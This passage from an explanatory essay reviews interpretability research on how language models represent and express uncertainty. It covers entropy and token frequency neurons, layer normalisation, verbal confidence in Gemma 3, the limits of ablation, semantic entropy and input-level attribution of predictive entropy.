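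One of these neurons, 23.417, makes common tokens less likely. This moves the output closer to the token frequencies because the model tends to overpredict common tokens. Suppose three tokens have frequencies of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the model gives them 78%, 20% and 2%, in proportion to the squares of the frequencies. Subtracting the log frequency from each logit restores 60%, 30% and 10% and raises the entropy from 0.59 to 0.90 nats.

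Token frequency neurons change the logits directly, so their effect does not depend on normalisation. Unlike a uniform rescaling of the logits, they can also change which token ranks first. Stolfo and colleagues also found them in GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B, although in GPT-2 small the entropy neurons had a much larger effect on the distance from the token frequencies.

### What later studies changed

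If entropy neurons work through layer normalisation, removing normalisation should disable them. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this on all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the variable divisor with a fixed number, one normalisation block at a time, and continued training to let the models adapt. The entropy neurons became inactive, which supports the proposed mechanism.

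The models nevertheless worked almost as well without entropy neurons. On filtered text, the loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best version with normalisation, and further training did not close the gap. On a broader text collection, however, the largest model's average loss was 130 instead of about 2.4, although its median loss rose only from 1.01 to 1.09. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the model was extremely overconfident on a very small number of sequences. This resembles the mistakes that entropy neurons mitigate, but normalisation affects every component, so the experiment does not show that the missing neurons caused the failure.

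Entropy neurons may not explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) selected ten entropy neurons in the last layer of each model and found that base and post-trained versions largely shared them. The shared neurons also had similar weights, and the paper concludes that they cannot explain the difference in confidence. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because a neuron with the same output weights could be more active after post-training.

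*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) investigates whether entropy neurons regulate copying when a prompt contradicts what the model has learned. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes internal representations of the entropy of the next prediction and of surprise, which is how unlikely the model considered the latest token. When a token was more or less surprising than expected, the entropy of the next prediction changed roughly in proportion. In chat format, entropy fell even after tokens with the expected amount of surprise. Output entropy therefore depends partly on the preceding text and its format, not only on the question's difficulty.

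### How a model states its confidence

Users of a chat model often cannot see its probabilities, but they can ask it how sure it is. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied where this stated confidence comes from. Their main experiments used Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. The model's stated confidence was somewhat informative. Correct answers received a higher rating than incorrect ones about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

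The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating, ending in a colon. The model might assess the answer only at the colon, when it has to give the rating. Alternatively, it might have assessed the answer already and stored the result at the line break. Kumaran and colleagues tested these possibilities with four kinds of intervention:

- Adding a "high confidence" or "low confidence" direction to the internal activity at the line break changed the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the colon, the same kind of change worked best in layers 30 to 35.
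- Replacing the answer with average activity reduced high ratings to the lowest class. Restoring the original activity at the line break alone brought the confidence partly back.
- Replacing the activity at the line break with an average over many questions partly disrupted the ratings.
- Copying the activity at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, and the reverse raised it. Copying between two questions with the same confidence had much less effect.

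The swaps are the best evidence that the line break holds information about confidence and not just about the content of the answer. The effects also appear at the line break several layers before they appear at the colon, which is consistent with this. Restoring the activity at the colon in late layers brought the rating back almost completely, but this is weak evidence about where the assessment happens, because the model produces its rating directly from that activity.

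The stored activity also explained variation in the ratings that the answer's token probabilities did not, so stated confidence reflects more than those probabilities. This qualifies the 2024 results, because entropy neurons act on next-token probabilities, while a rating seems to draw on an assessment computed earlier in other parts of the model. Kumaran and colleagues report similar evidence from two other models, but their main experiments did not let the model reason in writing before giving a rating.

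### Is the uncertainty located in the neuron?

Changing a neuron's activity can change a model's confidence even if many other parts of the model also control that confidence. Suppose two entropy neurons each add a component of length √1.5 to a vector of length 1, and all three are perpendicular to one another. The total length is √(1 + 1.5 + 1.5) = 2, so the logits are again 1, 0.5 and 0, and the entropy is 1.02 nats. Removing either neuron lowers the entropy by only 0.04, but removing both lowers it by 0.19. This interaction comes entirely from the way normalisation combines the components' lengths. Neither neuron changes when the other is removed, whereas a backup attention head might change when another head is removed.

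Kumaran and colleagues consider a similar explanation for the partial effects at the line break. Other layers may hold the same information, or other pathways may compensate when one fails. These possibilities are hard to tell apart by changing one layer at a time.

The result also depends on what replaces the removed activity, so a single test may not show how much a component matters. Stolfo and colleagues tested an attention head that helps GPT-2 small continue repeated text. When they forced the head to look only at the first token, which effectively switches it off, the average activity of neuron 11.2378 fell from about 9 to 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average output during repeated text, the neuron's activity fell only to about 8. The average still carries a general signal that the text is repeating, so the neuron seems to respond mostly to this signal and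 not to the particular token.

Fixing a neuron at its average activity can hide its effect completely, because this test measures only the effect of variation in that activity across inputs. If an entropy neuron had the same activity for every input, replacing that activity with its average would change nothing, although setting it to zero might double every logit.

Holding normalisation fixed also affects the results, and not only for entropy neurons. Baroni and colleagues measured the direct effect of each attention head in the original GPT-2 small, then estimated it with the normalisation divisor held constant. The estimates were off by 49% of the average effect. In the version of the model without normalisation, the error was zero.

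### Being sure and knowing the answer

Entropy neurons can make a model's output sharper or flatter without adding information about the answer. Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge having no precise definition of confidence and using entropy and the distance from token frequencies as rough substitutes. Their tests also concern the next token, not the truth of a whole answer.

*Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems* (2026) reports a case in which entropy and accuracy were almost unrelated. GPT-4o mini's accuracy varied by 33 percentage points between categories of 1,000 questions each, while its average token entropy varied by only 0.019 nats. In three other comparisons, accuracy ranged from 0% to 100% and entropy was still nearly constant. The paper concludes that safety filters based on entropy cannot distinguish knowledge from confabulation.

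However, at least the three-model comparison used a temperature of 0.1, which divides all logits by 0.1 before a token is chosen. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 20, 10 and 0, and the entropy drops from 0.83 to about 0.0005 nats. If the recorded probabilities included this step, their entropy would have been close to zero whether or not the model was likely to answer correctly. Stolfo and colleagues and Kumaran and colleagues both cite other studies which found that token probabilities match accuracy fairly well on multiple-choice questions. The result is a reason to test entropy on the task at hand before relying on it, but it does not show that entropy is always uninformative.

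Averaging over tokens can also hide uncertainty about the answer. Suppose a model writes a ten-token sentence in which the first token is equally likely to begin either of two names, and every later token is certain. The first token has an entropy of 0.69 nats, but the average over the sentence is 0.07. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes an alternative called semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and calculates the entropy over the groups. In the example, its expected value would be close to 0.69 nats. The method also ignores differences in wording, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

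Semantic entropy still measures how much a model's answers agree in meaning, not whether they are correct. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is zero. Attributing this low entropy to a neuron or training example would correctly identify a source of the model's certainty, but not a source of knowledge, because the answer is wrong.

### Same function, different weights

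Entropy, semantic entropy and stated confidence depend only on a model's outputs, so they stay the same if we change the weights without changing the function. Variance influence also stays the same when we make such a change to the finished model, provided that we measure it by actually retraining and keep the training procedure the same. Influence-function estimates of variance influence can change if they use damping.

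Claims about single neurons are more fragile. Stolfo and colleagues look for entropy neurons by their large output weights and small direct effect on the logits. We could split one such neuron into ten identical copies, each with a tenth of its output weights, without changing the network's function. Each copy's weights might then be too small for the search to find, but together the copies would shrink the logits as much as before. A claim about the effect of the whole group is therefore safer than one about the importance of any one neuron.

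Even the directions that the unembedding matrix maps close to zero depend partly on the parameterisation. Layer normalisation usually multiplies each coordinate by a trained factor before the unembedding. A factor of 0.01 followed by a matrix entry of 1 has the same effect as a factor of 1 followed by an entry of 0.01, but only the second matrix appears to map that coordinate close to zero. Stolfo and colleagues therefore multiply these factors into the matrix before analysing it. They also subtract a common constant from the logits, which doesn't change the softmax output. These steps remove some of the arbitrary choices, but not the freedom to split neurons.

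Training choices may affect whether a model develops entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training. The version with dropout had more directions with little effect on the logits, which may make entropy neurons more likely.

The evidence on stated confidence depends less on the choice of coordinates. Kumaran and colleagues copied the entire activity vector at one token and layer, so rotating the coordinates and adjusting the surrounding weights to compensate would not change the result. But another model with the same outputs could store its confidence somewhere other than the line break.

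Attributing uncertainty to the input avoids these problems. Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, divide the entropy of an image classifier's prediction among the pixels. In the simplest version, they move in a straight line from a reference image x⁰ to the actual image x and add up each pixel's effect on the entropy along the way:

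share of pixel i = (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) · ∫₀¹ ∂H/∂xᵢ dα

where the derivative is taken at x⁰ + α(x − x⁰). The shares add up to H(x) − H(x⁰). For a classifier of cats and dogs, this method traced part of the uncertainty about one photograph to a leash and a human hand.

The calculation uses only the function and its derivatives with respect to the input, so a given pixel gets the same share of the entropy in any two networks that compute the same function. The shares can change, however, with the choice of reference image and the path between it and the original. Perez and colleagues use a generative model to find a similar image that the classifier puts in the same class with almost no uncertainty, and to construct a path of realistic images between the two. The shares then account for nearly all of the entropy.
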